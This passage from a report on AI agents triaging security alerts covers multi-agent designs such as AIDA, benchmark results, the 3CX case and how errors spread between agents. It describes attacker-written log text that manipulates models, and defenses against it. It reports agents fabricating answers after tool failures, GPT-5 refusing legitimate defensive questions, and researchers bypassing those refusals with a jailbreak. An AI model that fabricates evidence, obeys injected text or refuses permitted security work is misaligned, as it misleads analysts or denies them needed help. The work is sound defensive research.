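Both reviews lowered F1, Self-Refine from 0.665 to 0.550 and Chain-of-Verification from 0.669 to 0.371. Self-Refine mainly added false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification mainly changed escalations to dismissals, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. Analysts in a SOC can work through 57 extra false alarms, but they would probably never see the 54 more attack alerts that Chain-of-Verification dismissed.

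The agents also put no more work into dismissing an alert than into escalating it. For each method, the average number of tool calls before the two decisions differed by no more than 25 percent. Four of the five methods found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. It would be better to find more before a dismissal, because an analyst can still fill the gaps after an escalation. None of the five methods explicitly required a fuller investigation before a dismissal.

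### How AIDA reaches a decision

The researchers designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) around these problems. It has four components, which the researchers call agents, although one of them contains no language model:

1. The Strategist, a language model, reads the alert and requests searches, up to five in each round.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches. It records whether each one found matching records, found nothing or failed to run, so the other components can't mistake a broken search for an empty one.
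3. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict, with a confidence score and references to the evidence. If it has used up its five searches, it must decide on what it has.
4. The Adversary, a separate model call, reads the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the proposal or that specific evidence is missing. It can't run searches.
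5. The Judge, another model call, weighs the proposal and the objection against the evidence. It escalates the alert, dismisses it, or orders another round and names the missing evidence. In the third round it must decide.

Each step goes into an append-only ledger, where the components can add entries but can't change or delete them. A later round can therefore reverse a proposal without hiding why the Strategist made it. The researchers haven't tested how analysts would use this ledger.

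To escalate an alert, the Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity, which may be in the alert itself. To dismiss one, it needs either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. Failing to find related attack activity isn't enough. If an investigation meets neither standard by the third round, the Judge still has to choose. Under its instructions, a missed attack is much worse than an unnecessary escalation, but escalation isn't automatic.

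In the paper's worked example, the alert is for a successful mail login by the user rebecca.blake from an internal address. The Strategist finds seven successful logins in three minutes and proposes escalating the alert, with a confidence of 0.95, because the logins seem too fast for a person. The Adversary objects that the evidence contains no failed logins or logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge agrees with the Adversary and closes the alert after one round.

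The verdict was correct, but it sounded more certain than the evidence justified. An intruder using the user's computer and a saved password could also log in successfully several times from an internal address. The test couldn't reveal this weakness because all 433 of its mail-login alerts were harmless.

### Results on the same alerts

AIDA missed far fewer attack alerts than Direct-Prompt, the best of the five methods:

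| | Direct-Prompt | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts missed, of 225 | 91 (40.4%) | 7 (3.1%) |
| Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 | 1 | 12 |
| Share of all alerts escalated | 10.8% | 18.4% |
| F1 | 0.744 | 0.958 |
| Tokens per alert | 5,075 | 33,942 |
| Cost per alert | $0.016 | $0.109 |

Analysts would have more to read, but nearly all the additional escalations are real attack alerts. AIDA made more tool calls before dismissing an alert (4.79 on average) than before escalating one (2.27). An investigation took 12.7 seconds.

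Attacks make up 18 percent of the alerts in this test, a larger share than in most SOCs. If AIDA had the same error rates in the SOC from the first section, with 50 real attacks among 10,000 alerts a week, it would catch about 48 of them and raise about 117 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 95 percent to 29 percent, and the week's investigations would cost about $1,090. That would still be a very good result, if the error rates held.

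### Where the improvement came from

The argument between AIDA's components, which its name and design emphasize, reduced false alarms but not missed attacks. With GPT-4.1, the Strategist proposed escalating all 218 of the attack alerts that AIDA caught, along with 43 harmless ones. The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 of the 1,247 alerts, each time correctly stopping a harmless alert from reaching an analyst, which left 12 false alarms. It never turned a proposed dismissal into an escalation, and it never ordered a second round.

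The researchers also ran reduced versions of AIDA on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack. The reported precision and recall correspond to these counts:

| Version | Attack alerts missed | False alarms | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
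| Complete AIDA | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

All these versions keep the Executor and the ledger. The complete system has the highest F1, but it missed as many attack alerts as the Strategist alone and used more than five times as many tokens. If missed attacks matter most, the version without the Adversary looks best, although its advantage of two alerts could easily be due to chance. The only clear effect was a drop in performance when the Adversary made the final decision instead of the Judge. The complete system's gains over the Strategist alone and over the version without the Adversary were not statistically significant.

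The Strategist's instructions probably explain much of this. They describe dismissal as the higher-stakes decision and tell the model to try other searches when the first ones find little. They also tell it that the text of a scanning alert is often the only available evidence. Such instructions would be easy to add to a single agent. This fits the comparisons in the previous section, where much of the benefit credited to teams of agents may have come from better instructions and context.

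AIDA's performance also varies widely with the model. On the same 300 alerts, the complete system produced these results:

| Model | Attack alerts missed, of 54 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.952 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4 | 1 | 0.952 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0 | 31 | 0.777 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 | 5 | 0.717 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 30 | 0.656 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 43 | 0.098 |

Qwen3.5 9B, one of the smallest models in the test, equaled GPT-4.1. Gemma4 31B ranked well below both by F1 but missed nothing. It escalated 85 of the 300 alerts, and a team with time to read that many might reasonably prefer it.

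Extra rounds helped only some models. GPT-OSS 120B used them to correct seven wrong proposals and didn't change any correct ones to wrong. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 but changed 33 correct proposals to wrong ones.

### Two rules that would have done better

These results depend heavily on which alerts are in the test. Of the 225 attack alerts, 187 came from one detection rule, which fires when a web server answers a request with a 400 error. Another 33 came from a rule for repeated 400 errors from the same source. Neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample.

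A program that escalated every alert from these two rules and dismissed everything else would catch 220 attack alerts, miss five and raise no false alarms. Its F1 would be 440/445, or about 0.99, compared with 0.958 for AIDA.

Choosing those two rules required seeing the correct answers first, and the program would be useless on most networks, where broken links and faulty software also cause 400 errors. But the calculation shows that an agent could do very well on this test by recognizing one kind of alert, without investigating anything. It doesn't establish that AIDA did this, although the instruction about scanning alerts suits this mix of alerts unusually well, and the researchers adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording.

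AIDA did much worse on attacks other than web scanning. It caught 217 of the 220 alerts from two kinds of web scanning, in which the intruder probed the server for hidden directories or for flaws in WordPress, a program for running websites. It caught only one of the other five attack alerts, which came from a scan for network services and from the intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a detection rate, but gaining these rights is the stage of the attack that would worry a SOC most. Three of the seven alerts AIDA missed overall were identical to harmless log lines apart from the time and process number, so an agent would have needed other evidence to recognize them.

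The scores also measure performance per alert rather than per attack. All 225 attack alerts belong to one campaign, and Direct-Prompt's 134 correct escalations might well have been enough for an analyst to discover it. The same 40 percent false-negative rate would be much more serious in an attack that raised only two or three alerts.

A second recording gives some evidence that AIDA works beyond the first. It has 337 alerts, about 6 percent of them from the attack, and covers a wider range of attacks, including password cracking, remote commands and data theft. With its instructions unchanged, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.927. The Judge correctly overruled the Strategist on seven mail logins. For the one attack alert that AIDA missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a larger scan and found only the original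 alert. The Adversary and the Judge accepted this incomplete evidence.

That is encouraging, but 20 attack alerts is a small sample, and this recording belongs to the same dataset family as the first. The researchers don't break these alerts down by rule, so a similar shortcut might work here too. They also didn't run the five simpler methods on this recording.

Another reason for caution is that the five methods ran only on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. A current model might be less likely to treat an empty search as a sign that nothing is wrong, and might be better at reviewing its own work. AIDA's advantage could then be much smaller. Rerunning Direct-Prompt with a current model and AIDA's instructions would be an easy way to test this.

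### When the evidence is already there

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on an easier version of the task. Its benchmark, SIABench, contains 135 alerts, 55 real and 80 false. Each alert comes with a packet capture, a recording of the network traffic around it. The agent can run analysis programs on this file but doesn't have to work out where else to look.

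| Model | Real alerts dismissed, of 55 | False alerts escalated, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 |

GPT-5 has the highest accuracy, at 98 percent. Claude missed two fewer real alerts but raised seven false alarms. A SOC might prefer that trade-off, but the counts are too small to tell the two models apart reliably.

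These miss rates, from 2 to 15 percent, are far below those of the five methods on ALERT-BENCH. The newer models may explain part of the difference, but even GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, missed only 15 percent. Supplying the evidence probably matters a great deal, since an agent that already has the right file can't be misled by a poorly chosen SIEM search. The files may also have made the answer too easy. Real networks mix harmless and malicious traffic, but for many of the false alerts the capture apparently contained only harmless traffic, so a model could answer correctly by checking whether the file contained any attack.

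Full investigations were harder for the models. Jajodia and colleagues also asked them 229 questions about 25 incidents, such as which file an attacker had downloaded. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered an average of 82 percent of each incident's questions correctly, but got every question right in only eight incidents. One wrong answer often led to others. For instance, a model that failed to extract a malicious document from the traffic couldn't answer questions about its contents. This is less of a problem for triage than for the work that follows, because an agent can decide that an alert deserves an analyst's attention without fully reconstructing the incident.

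The wording of a question also affected the answer. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini which address was responsible for a port scan, it chose the wrong machine based on traffic volume. When they first asked whether there was evidence of a scan, it examined connections to individual ports and named the right one. This is a single example with a weak model, but alert titles can have the same effect because they often name the suspected attack.

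How much a method helps also depends on the model. Requiring a model to write down its reasoning before each action raised GPT-4o's score on malware analysis from 30.6 to 58.9 percent, but made no significant difference for GPT-5. This is further reason to doubt that methods would rank the same on ALERT-BENCH with current models.

GPT-5 also flagged some of the defensive questions as policy violations, as the commercial models did at Hugging Face. The researchers completed the test with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions, but a SOC can't sensibly depend on jailbreaks. Its orchestration rules should pass an alert to a person whenever the model refuses to analyze it, instead of treating the missing verdict as a dismissal.

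### The 3CX alerts

People also close alerts about real attacks because a check found nothing. 3CX, which sells phone software to businesses, says it has 12 million users. In March 2023, official versions of its desktop app contained malicious code that attackers had hidden there. On 22 March, SentinelOne's security software, which monitors how programs behave, began detecting the app much more often, and it quarantined the installers (SentinelOne, 2023).

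Some customers asked about the warnings on 3CX's user forum. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, the moderators appeared to blame them on a SentinelOne error and told customers to contact that company. The security company CrowdStrike made the attack public on 29 March, a week after the spike began.

Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes Nick Galea, the head of 3CX, who told The Register why the company had considered an alert about its app a false positive. 3CX had checked the app on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, and the scan found nothing. Galea said false positives were "not unusual for VoIP apps" (apps for calls over the internet). The company checked again a few days later and got the same result.

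A clean antivirus scan resembles an agent's empty search. Antivirus scans are good at recognizing known malware, but this malware was new, so a clean result was weak evidence that the app was safe. Repeating the scan added little and didn't explain the suspicious behavior that SentinelOne's software had detected. An agent could make the same mistake by relying on how analysts had closed similar alerts, because false alarms about phone apps were common. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the case to argue that AI verdicts need stronger evidence.

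Fortinet, another security company, reports that many of 3CX's customers took the detections for false positives and told their security software to make an exception for them. An exception goes further than closing a single alert because it also dismisses future alerts, including any that come with better evidence.

This was especially risky because the malware waited seven days after installation before fetching its final component, which stole information. An investigator who looked on the first day would have found no theft. In Fortinet's own product, installing the app triggered a false positive, which the clean version also triggered. The final component triggered a different alert that is very rarely false. An exception limited to the first alert would have been safe, but an exception for the whole app could have hidden the second.

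Treating the app as malicious also disrupted customers' work. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a customer who complained that the company's security software had "demolished" a call center by blocking the app, which left it without customer calls for a day. Some customers overrode the block. The company says they regretted it, but it gives no details and is promoting its own product. Most of the disruption came from the block, so having an analyst investigate instead would have left the phones working. The answer might not have come quickly, since Palo Alto Networks' own researchers needed almost a day to work out what their software had detected.

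## How errors at one stage reach the next

A wrong verdict often starts with a mistake several stages earlier. Take the alert about the accountant's 02:10 login and the 900 downloaded files, and suppose that someone really had stolen the password and used the same phone to log in to a second account. The evidence can go wrong on its way to the final verdict:

- The report from the agent that checks logins may leave out the second account, so the evidence is lost.
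- A time-zone error may turn 02:10 into 10:10, when the accountant is normally at work, so the evidence is distorted.
- An agent's search of the travel records may fail, and it may write that the accountant is on a business trip. That evidence is invented.

Any of these errors could lead the final agent to dismiss the alert, but they need different fixes. An analyst can detect invented evidence by asking for the record that supports it. This doesn't work for lost evidence, because there is no statement to check.

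The categories roughly match those in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which lists agents failing to retrieve evidence, failing to share it, misreading it or making it up.

Ordinary software can lose evidence too. Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, had a small model classify 50 log entries by type of threat. A program looked for each answer under the label "THREAT_TYPE", but the model had written "Threat Type", so the program discarded every answer and the model scored zero. When a more tolerant program read the same answers, 76 percent were correct. Both programs could read the model's severity ratings. If the strict program stood between two agents, the second agent would receive a severity rating for every entry but no threat types.

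One kind of error can also turn into another, as when missing data leads to a false claim. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes a tool that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and an agent that then writes about "the records" as if it had them all. The next agent lacks 9,000 records and wrongly assumes that nothing is missing.

Agents also seem more likely to make up answers when a tool returns partial results. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that when agents' tools were made to fail, 6 to 26 percent of runs ended with a confident, made-up answer. The share reached 38 percent when the tool returned partial data. When the tool refused outright, agents tended to admit that they had failed.

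### Five good stages in a row

Suppose 1,000 attacks take place, and each of the five stages up to the decision passes on 98 percent of the attacks that reach it.

| Stage | Attacks that reach it | Attacks it passes on | Attacks it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |
| Normalize | 980 | 960 | 20 |
| Select | 960 | 941 | 19 |
| Investigate | 941 | 922 | 19 |
| Decide | 922 | 904 | 18 |

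The chain catches 904 of the 1,000 attacks, or about 90 percent. That share can be written as (980/1,000) × (960/980) × (941/960) × (922/941) × (904/922), because each stage's output is the next stage's input and the numbers in between cancel. In general,

`R = r1 × r2 × r3 × r4 × r5`

where R is the recall of the whole chain and each r is one stage's recall on the attacks that reach it. Here that is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.904. For the chain to catch 99 percent, each stage would need a recall of about 99.8 percent.

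The formula is exact only if each stage's recall is calculated on the attacks that reach it, but teams usually test the stages separately. If each of the five stages misses 20 of the same 1,000 test attacks, the chain could catch as few as 90 percent of them, if every stage misses different attacks, or as many as 98 percent, if they all miss the same ones.

A weak stage limits how many attacks the later stages can catch. If the selection stage has a recall of 70 percent and the other four stages each have 98 percent, the chain catches about 65 percent of attacks. Making the other four perfect would raise this only to 70 percent, whereas improving selection to 98 percent would raise it to 90 percent. A team that buys a better model for its final agent may therefore gain very little.

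A team can catch an attack that a stage has lost only if the attack reaches the analyst by another route. For example, if a separate set of rules caught half of the 96 attacks that this chain misses, the team would catch about 95 percent of all attacks.

### What a summary can't give back

The data processing inequality, the mathematical argument against handoffs between agents, means that if an attack and a harmless event produce the same summary, nobody who reads only the summary can tell them apart.

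Suppose 100 cases over several years all produce the summary "login from a new country at night, 900 files downloaded". Five are thefts and the rest are business trips. An agent that sees only the summary cannot tell the cases apart, so it can only escalate all 100, dismiss all 100, or pick some at random. Now suppose the full logs show an unfamiliar phone in all five thefts and in only ten of the business trips. An agent that looks up the phone can escalate just those 15 cases and still catch every theft. The inequality no longer applies because this agent uses the full logs as well as the summary.

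*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* argues that an agent with all the evidence can in principle do at least as well as one that receives only a summary, because it could write the same summary itself and decide from that. In practice it can do worse, because models overlook details in long texts.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) tries to measure how much more often an agent fails when it starts from a summary instead of the full material, after allowing for the mistakes that long texts cause. This increase is zero when the summary contains everything relevant to the question, so whether a summary is good enough depends on what someone later asks. For example, a count of failed logins per address is enough to detect password guessing, but it doesn't show which accounts the attacker tried.

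The loss grows when agents summarize other agents' summaries. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text puzzles whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. One agent played eight rounds of a puzzle and kept its full history. In a second arrangement, eight agents played one round each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. A note could hold all the rules, but after eight rounds the chain had got only about as far as the single agent had after four. All six models tested did worse in the chain.

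Liu then changed one thing at a time. When each new agent received the complete record, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm in itself. When each agent still received only a short note, but its writer could read the record of every earlier round, the stronger models recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss on the puzzles where it was largest. Telling the writers to record their evidence or keep a structured list of findings helped little.

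Puzzle rules that take several rounds to work out are harder to pass on than an address or a username, so the loss may be smaller for simple facts about an attack. But some conclusions in an investigation, such as which account the intruder used first, can be drawn only from many events. If several agents work on a case one after another, each should update the case summary from the stored events, not just edit the previous summary.

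### Why several reviewers can be wrong together

Adding reviewers helps less when they all read the same summary, because none of them sees the evidence it leaves out. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 percent of attacks when the summary contains the important evidence, and all of them when it doesn't. If summaries leave that evidence out in 5 percent of attacks, a single reviewer misses 14.5 percent. With three reviewers who err independently, any one of whom can escalate, the share falls to 5.1 percent. With ten, it is still 5 percent. If three reviewers each gathered their own evidence instead, and each still missed 14.5 percent of attacks but independently of the others, all three would miss only 0.3 percent.

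Language models also make the same mistakes when the text in front of them is accurate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. To estimate how many independent opinions the nine models were worth, Kohli used the formula

`n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)`

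where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

The majority answer of the nine models was right 72 percent of the time. Kohli estimates that nine independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time. Kohli chose many questions on which people disagree, so the models would probably do better on clear-cut ones. But the estimate already allows for the questions' difficulty, which explained only a small part of the shortfall.

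*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports similarly that ten models were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Two versions of one model that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This is a problem for SOCs, whose reviewing agents are often the same model with different instructions. If three such agents agree to dismiss an alert, that provides much less assurance than if three analysts had investigated it separately and agreed.

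### How far one wrong statement spreads

Three experiments published in 2026 measured what happens to an error inside a group of agents. None of them used security logs.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of shared information. They gave groups of agents questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, then added a false fact to the material. In some runs every agent that read the shared task received the false fact, and in others only one agent did. They repeated this with three Qwen models and six ways of organizing the agents, including a simple sequence, a vote and a debate.

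An error in the shared material lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the error. Using a stronger model did not reliably prevent this loss. The largest of the three models was the most accurate without errors but still lost 21 to 33 points, depending on how the agents were organized. In a SOC, a badly parsed log or a faulty summary is shared material of this kind.

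Yu and colleagues also developed REPA, a method for predicting such effects. It measures how each agent reacts to an error in its input and combines these reactions in the order in which the agents run. REPA's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.84 on average, compared with 0.47 for a method that left out interactions between the agents. When the researchers disabled an agent and tried to identify it from the outputs, REPA found it 77 percent of the time. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most worked only 43 percent of the time, probably because an agent that receives bad input also produces unusual output.

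Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied how a single error spreads between agents. They built teams of three or four agents in six popular software frameworks, with roles such as engineer and reviewer. They gave one agent in each team an outdated notice about a change of data source and counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. In five frameworks, every agent eventually did. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89 percent of agents did. Assigning one agent to review the others' work did not reliably stop the error.

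How far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent. An error that began with another agent reached an average of 10 percent of agents in one framework and 16 percent in the other. A SOC with limited resources for checking should therefore start with the agents whose output many others read.

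These figures probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake would spread, because Xie and colleagues put the notice in the agent's own instructions. Models are trained to follow their instructions, and they may be less likely to accept a message from another agent.

The third experiment seems at first to contradict this one. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), one model answered questions on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and one or two others revised the answers in turn. In 250 runs with three models, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 in the first answer to 0.272 in the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

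The researchers followed the individual claims from one answer to the next to see why:

| What happened to a claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Unsupported and kept | 21.3% |
| Unsupported but weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Unsupported and made worse | 7.3% |
| Correct at first, then distorted or removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

Part of the improvement came from deleting claims, which removes unsupported statements but can also remove true ones. In a security case, a cautious reviewer could delete an unusual detail that is evidence of the attack.

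The choice of models may also explain some of the improvement. The average scores by model match the scores by position exactly, so GPT-5.3 apparently always wrote the first answer and Llama 3 70B the third. In a separate test of different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored between 0.326 and 0.338, which is better than GPT-5.3's average of 0.418 as the first writer but worse than the 0.272 scored by chains that ended with Llama. Revision seems to help, but by less than the main result suggests.

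The two experiments differ in whether the agents could use their training to spot errors. Training data includes a great deal about photosynthesis, so a model can recognize a false statement about it. But it doesn't cover whether an organization recently moved a data source or whether an accountant is travelling. SOC agents mostly deal with facts like these, so they can correct one another only by looking them up.

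The percentages shouldn't be applied to a SOC, because the experiments used encyclopedia questions, mathematics and small data-analysis tasks. The more general findings probably carry over, because they depend on how information moves between agents. An error in shared material does more damage than an error that only one agent sees, and a reviewer without access to the source often passes errors on.

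### Text that an attacker may have written

Attackers can influence some of the text in logs, and that text can sway a model's conclusions. A team can treat this as another source of distorted evidence, and several defenses reduce the risk.

One method is typed extraction, in which ordinary code copies values from a log line into fields that each accept only one type of content, such as a number, a time or a network address. The agent that gives the verdict sees these fields and a reference to the original line, but not the line itself. *NLLog* (2026) describes a related system that sits between the SIEM and the first analysts. It uses fixed rules to turn each type of log message into a plain English sentence and hides variable values such as addresses.

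However, the agent may need the hidden values. If it reads only "a login failed" twelve times, it can't tell whether all twelve attempts came from one address. Some useful values are also free text and don't fit a strict type. Extraction also introduces its own errors, as the poor results for matching log fields to OCSF names showed.

Another defense is to separate data from instructions. The program puts log text into a marked part of the model's context and tells the model to treat everything there as evidence and never as a request. This helps, but the model still reads both parts as one text, so nothing enforces the separation.

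In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (2026), Karanjai, Lu and colleagues tested stricter instructions together with an input filter and an output check, using 12,847 log entries and three commercial models. The combined defenses reduced successful manipulation by 90.4 percent, but 8.4 percent of the risk remained. If that means one attempt in twelve still works, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 58 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Karanjai and colleagues conclude that people should continue to oversee critical decisions.

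Teams can also limit what a misled agent can do, for example by giving it no tools. Such an agent, like Elastic's pattern agent, could still write something false, so the next agent has to treat its report as untrusted too.

Narrow permissions have a similar limit. An investigating agent may need to read one day of logs from the affected machines, and it rarely needs to change anything. But even with read-only access, it can cause a real attack to be dismissed. A team should also treat closing an alert as a permission and give it to as few agents as possible.

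Luo and colleagues developed Sieve, a system in which a model writes scripts to search raw logs. For logs that may contain untrusted text, they suggest removing suspicious text before the model sees a sample, having a person review the script, and comparing the results of several generated scripts. They say these layers of defense can't guarantee correct results, because a misled model could write a script that passes the safety checks and returns the wrong records. They don't intend Sieve for processing untrusted logs as they arrive.

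The most direct defense is to compare what agents write with the raw records. Xie and colleagues tested software that applies a general version of this check. It intercepts each message between agents and splits it into single claims. It lets through claims that follow from confirmed facts and returns contradictory ones to the sender. Depending on the setting, it also checks uncertain claims against a trusted source.

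The checking software kept a planted error out of the final result in 89 to 94 percent of runs, averaged over three frameworks, depending on how thoroughly it checked. When each agent reviewed its own messages instead, the figure was 32 percent. The most thorough setting used 57,610 tokens for each usable result, compared with 21,227 for the least thorough. Some individual results were weaker than the averages, including 58 percent for the least thorough setting in one test.

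Detecting errors helped very little unless the software also blocked them. With blocking switched off, the system kept the error out of 3.1 percent of final results, compared with 2.2 percent without any defense. A warning may therefore achieve very little if the next agent still reads the message it is attached to.

Xie and colleagues checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base they built for the experiment. A SOC has no ready-made list of true statements about an intrusion, so it would have to check claims against the original log lines.

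### Checks that stop an error

If every claim in an agent's report cites the events behind it, software can make it much easier to compare the report with the raw records. Suppose an agent reports twelve failed logins to web04 from 203.0.113.9. The software fetches the cited events, counts them and compares the addresses. If an event doesn't exist or contains a different address, the software returns the report to the agent before anyone else reads it. Each citation should lead to the original line as well as the processed record. Otherwise the software would miss a mapping error, such as swapped source and destination addresses, because the report and the processed record would both contain it.

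Code can't check every kind of claim this way. Another model has to judge whether the evidence supports a statement such as "the logins look automated". Xie and colleagues compared several models on this task. GPT-4o-mini accepted 20.5 percent of the unsupported claims, while a much smaller model built for comparing statements accepted only 2.3 percent. Judging by the percentages, the test covered only about 50 claims, but the results suggest that a general chat model isn't automatically the best choice.

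Tools should clearly distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed, so that agents invent less evidence. According to *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents recognized a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates how well agents detect wrong values, since they also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials in which the tool had worked.

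In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model for exact values, such as a server's processor load, that it could get only from a tool. The tool never returned a usable value. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value without a warning or gave a false reason for not answering.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
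|---|---|
| Error: time limit exceeded or server fault | 0.0% |
| "OK", with the answer cut off | 3.5% |
| "OK", with an empty result | 8.1% |
| "OK", with outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| "OK", with an unreadable value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

The model was honest every time the tool reported an error. The higher figures partly reflect a strict definition of dishonesty, which included repeating an unreadable value as if it were the answer. An analyst would notice that more easily than a realistic number the model had made up.

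Sethi and colleagues then required the model to write either "OK" or "FAILED" on a separate line before answering. This reduced dishonest answers from 14.1 percent to 0.9 percent overall. When the model wrote "FAILED", the rest of its answer was honest more than 99 percent of the time, so ordinary software can use that line to stop a bad answer. Most of the tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and fairly small model, and newer models may need this step less.

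It is safer still for the software that runs the search to set the code, as AIDA's Executor does, so that it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. But *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool can't detect that it was pointed at the wrong data. If an agent searches the wrong day, the search runs correctly and finds nothing. The result should therefore also state which logs and hours the search covered and how many records it examined. "No matches in 48,000 records" is some evidence that nothing happened, but if the search examined 0 records, the agent has to look elsewhere.

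A second agent that investigates independently can find evidence missing from the first agent's report. It should start from the original alert and write its own searches before it reads the first agent's summary. Using a different model for the second agent would reduce the chance of repeating the same mistake. Doing this for every alert could double the cost, so a team might reserve it for alerts that the first agent marks for dismissal.

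Yu and colleagues offer some evidence that retrieving documents for one well-chosen agent can be enough. When they gave documents to a single agent chosen with REPA, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval, and the system used 16 percent more tokens. Giving documents to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens in total and was clearly more accurate with only one of the three models. They added no false facts, so the test shows the value of extra evidence but not how well it corrects an error.

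Two agents that search the same SIEM share its gaps. If the server web04 has stopped sending logs, both will conclude that nothing happened there. At least one of them needs a source that doesn't depend on web04, such as the firewall's record of connections from 203.0.113.9.

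## What a human analyst can inspect

Suppose the alert about the accountant's 02:10 login reaches an analyst with the verdict "benign" and the explanation that the accountant is on a business trip. The analyst could look up the trip in the travel records, open the query the agent ran, or read the original login events. These checks take time, and forty other alerts may be waiting. The analyst also can't see some of the decisions behind the verdict, because engineers made them weeks earlier when they set up a parser or a filter.

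### What each stage leaves behind

| Stage | Record that can exist | Who normally sees it | Can someone reconstruct or reverse the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | list of sources, forwarding settings, volume counts | engineers | The settings, yes. Events that nobody collected are gone. |
| Normalize | parser and mapping versions, original log lines | engineers | Yes, if the team kept the original lines. |
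| Select | filter rules, scores, counts of excluded events | engineers | Yes for withheld events, slowly for archived ones, not for deleted ones. |
| Investigate | queries, results, messages between agents, stated reasoning | the analyst, if the alert gets that far and the analyst opens them | Yes, if the team stored the results. |
| Decide: escalate | verdict, summary, cited events | the analyst | Yes. The analyst can close the alert. |
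| Decide: dismiss | verdict, summary, reason for closing | often nobody | Someone can reopen the alert, but the attacker keeps the time gained. |
| Act | command, approval, result | the people handling the incident | It depends on the action. |

Some dismissed alerts have no investigation for an analyst to review. Elastic, for example, closes obvious false positives with fixed queries before its agents investigate the rest. The queries use no tokens, but if one is too broad, the agents and analysts who handle the remaining alerts have no way of noticing.

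To reconstruct an agent's decision, a reviewer needs the record from the time of the decision. Running the agent again is a poor substitute because the model may answer differently, the logs may have expired, and the directory that listed who owned a machine may have changed.

### Four kinds of evidence

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university. Two of the researchers worked there as first-tier analysts and built an agent, the Companion, that gathers evidence and drafts the report an analyst files when closing an alert. One of the Companion's mistakes shows how differently a raw event, a query result, a model's reasoning and a summary can describe the same case.

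A rule raised the alert because a Windows computer had contacted a public service that returns a machine's own internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses such services, and the alert linked to a page about one such program as background reading. The raw event established only that the connection took place. The Companion searched for related program activity on the computer and found nothing, which counted against an infection. It reasoned that the traffic matched the malware's behavior, and the draft report then named the malware as though it had been on the machine. Anyone who read only that conclusion would have seen the least reliable part of the case. An analyst closed the alert as benign.

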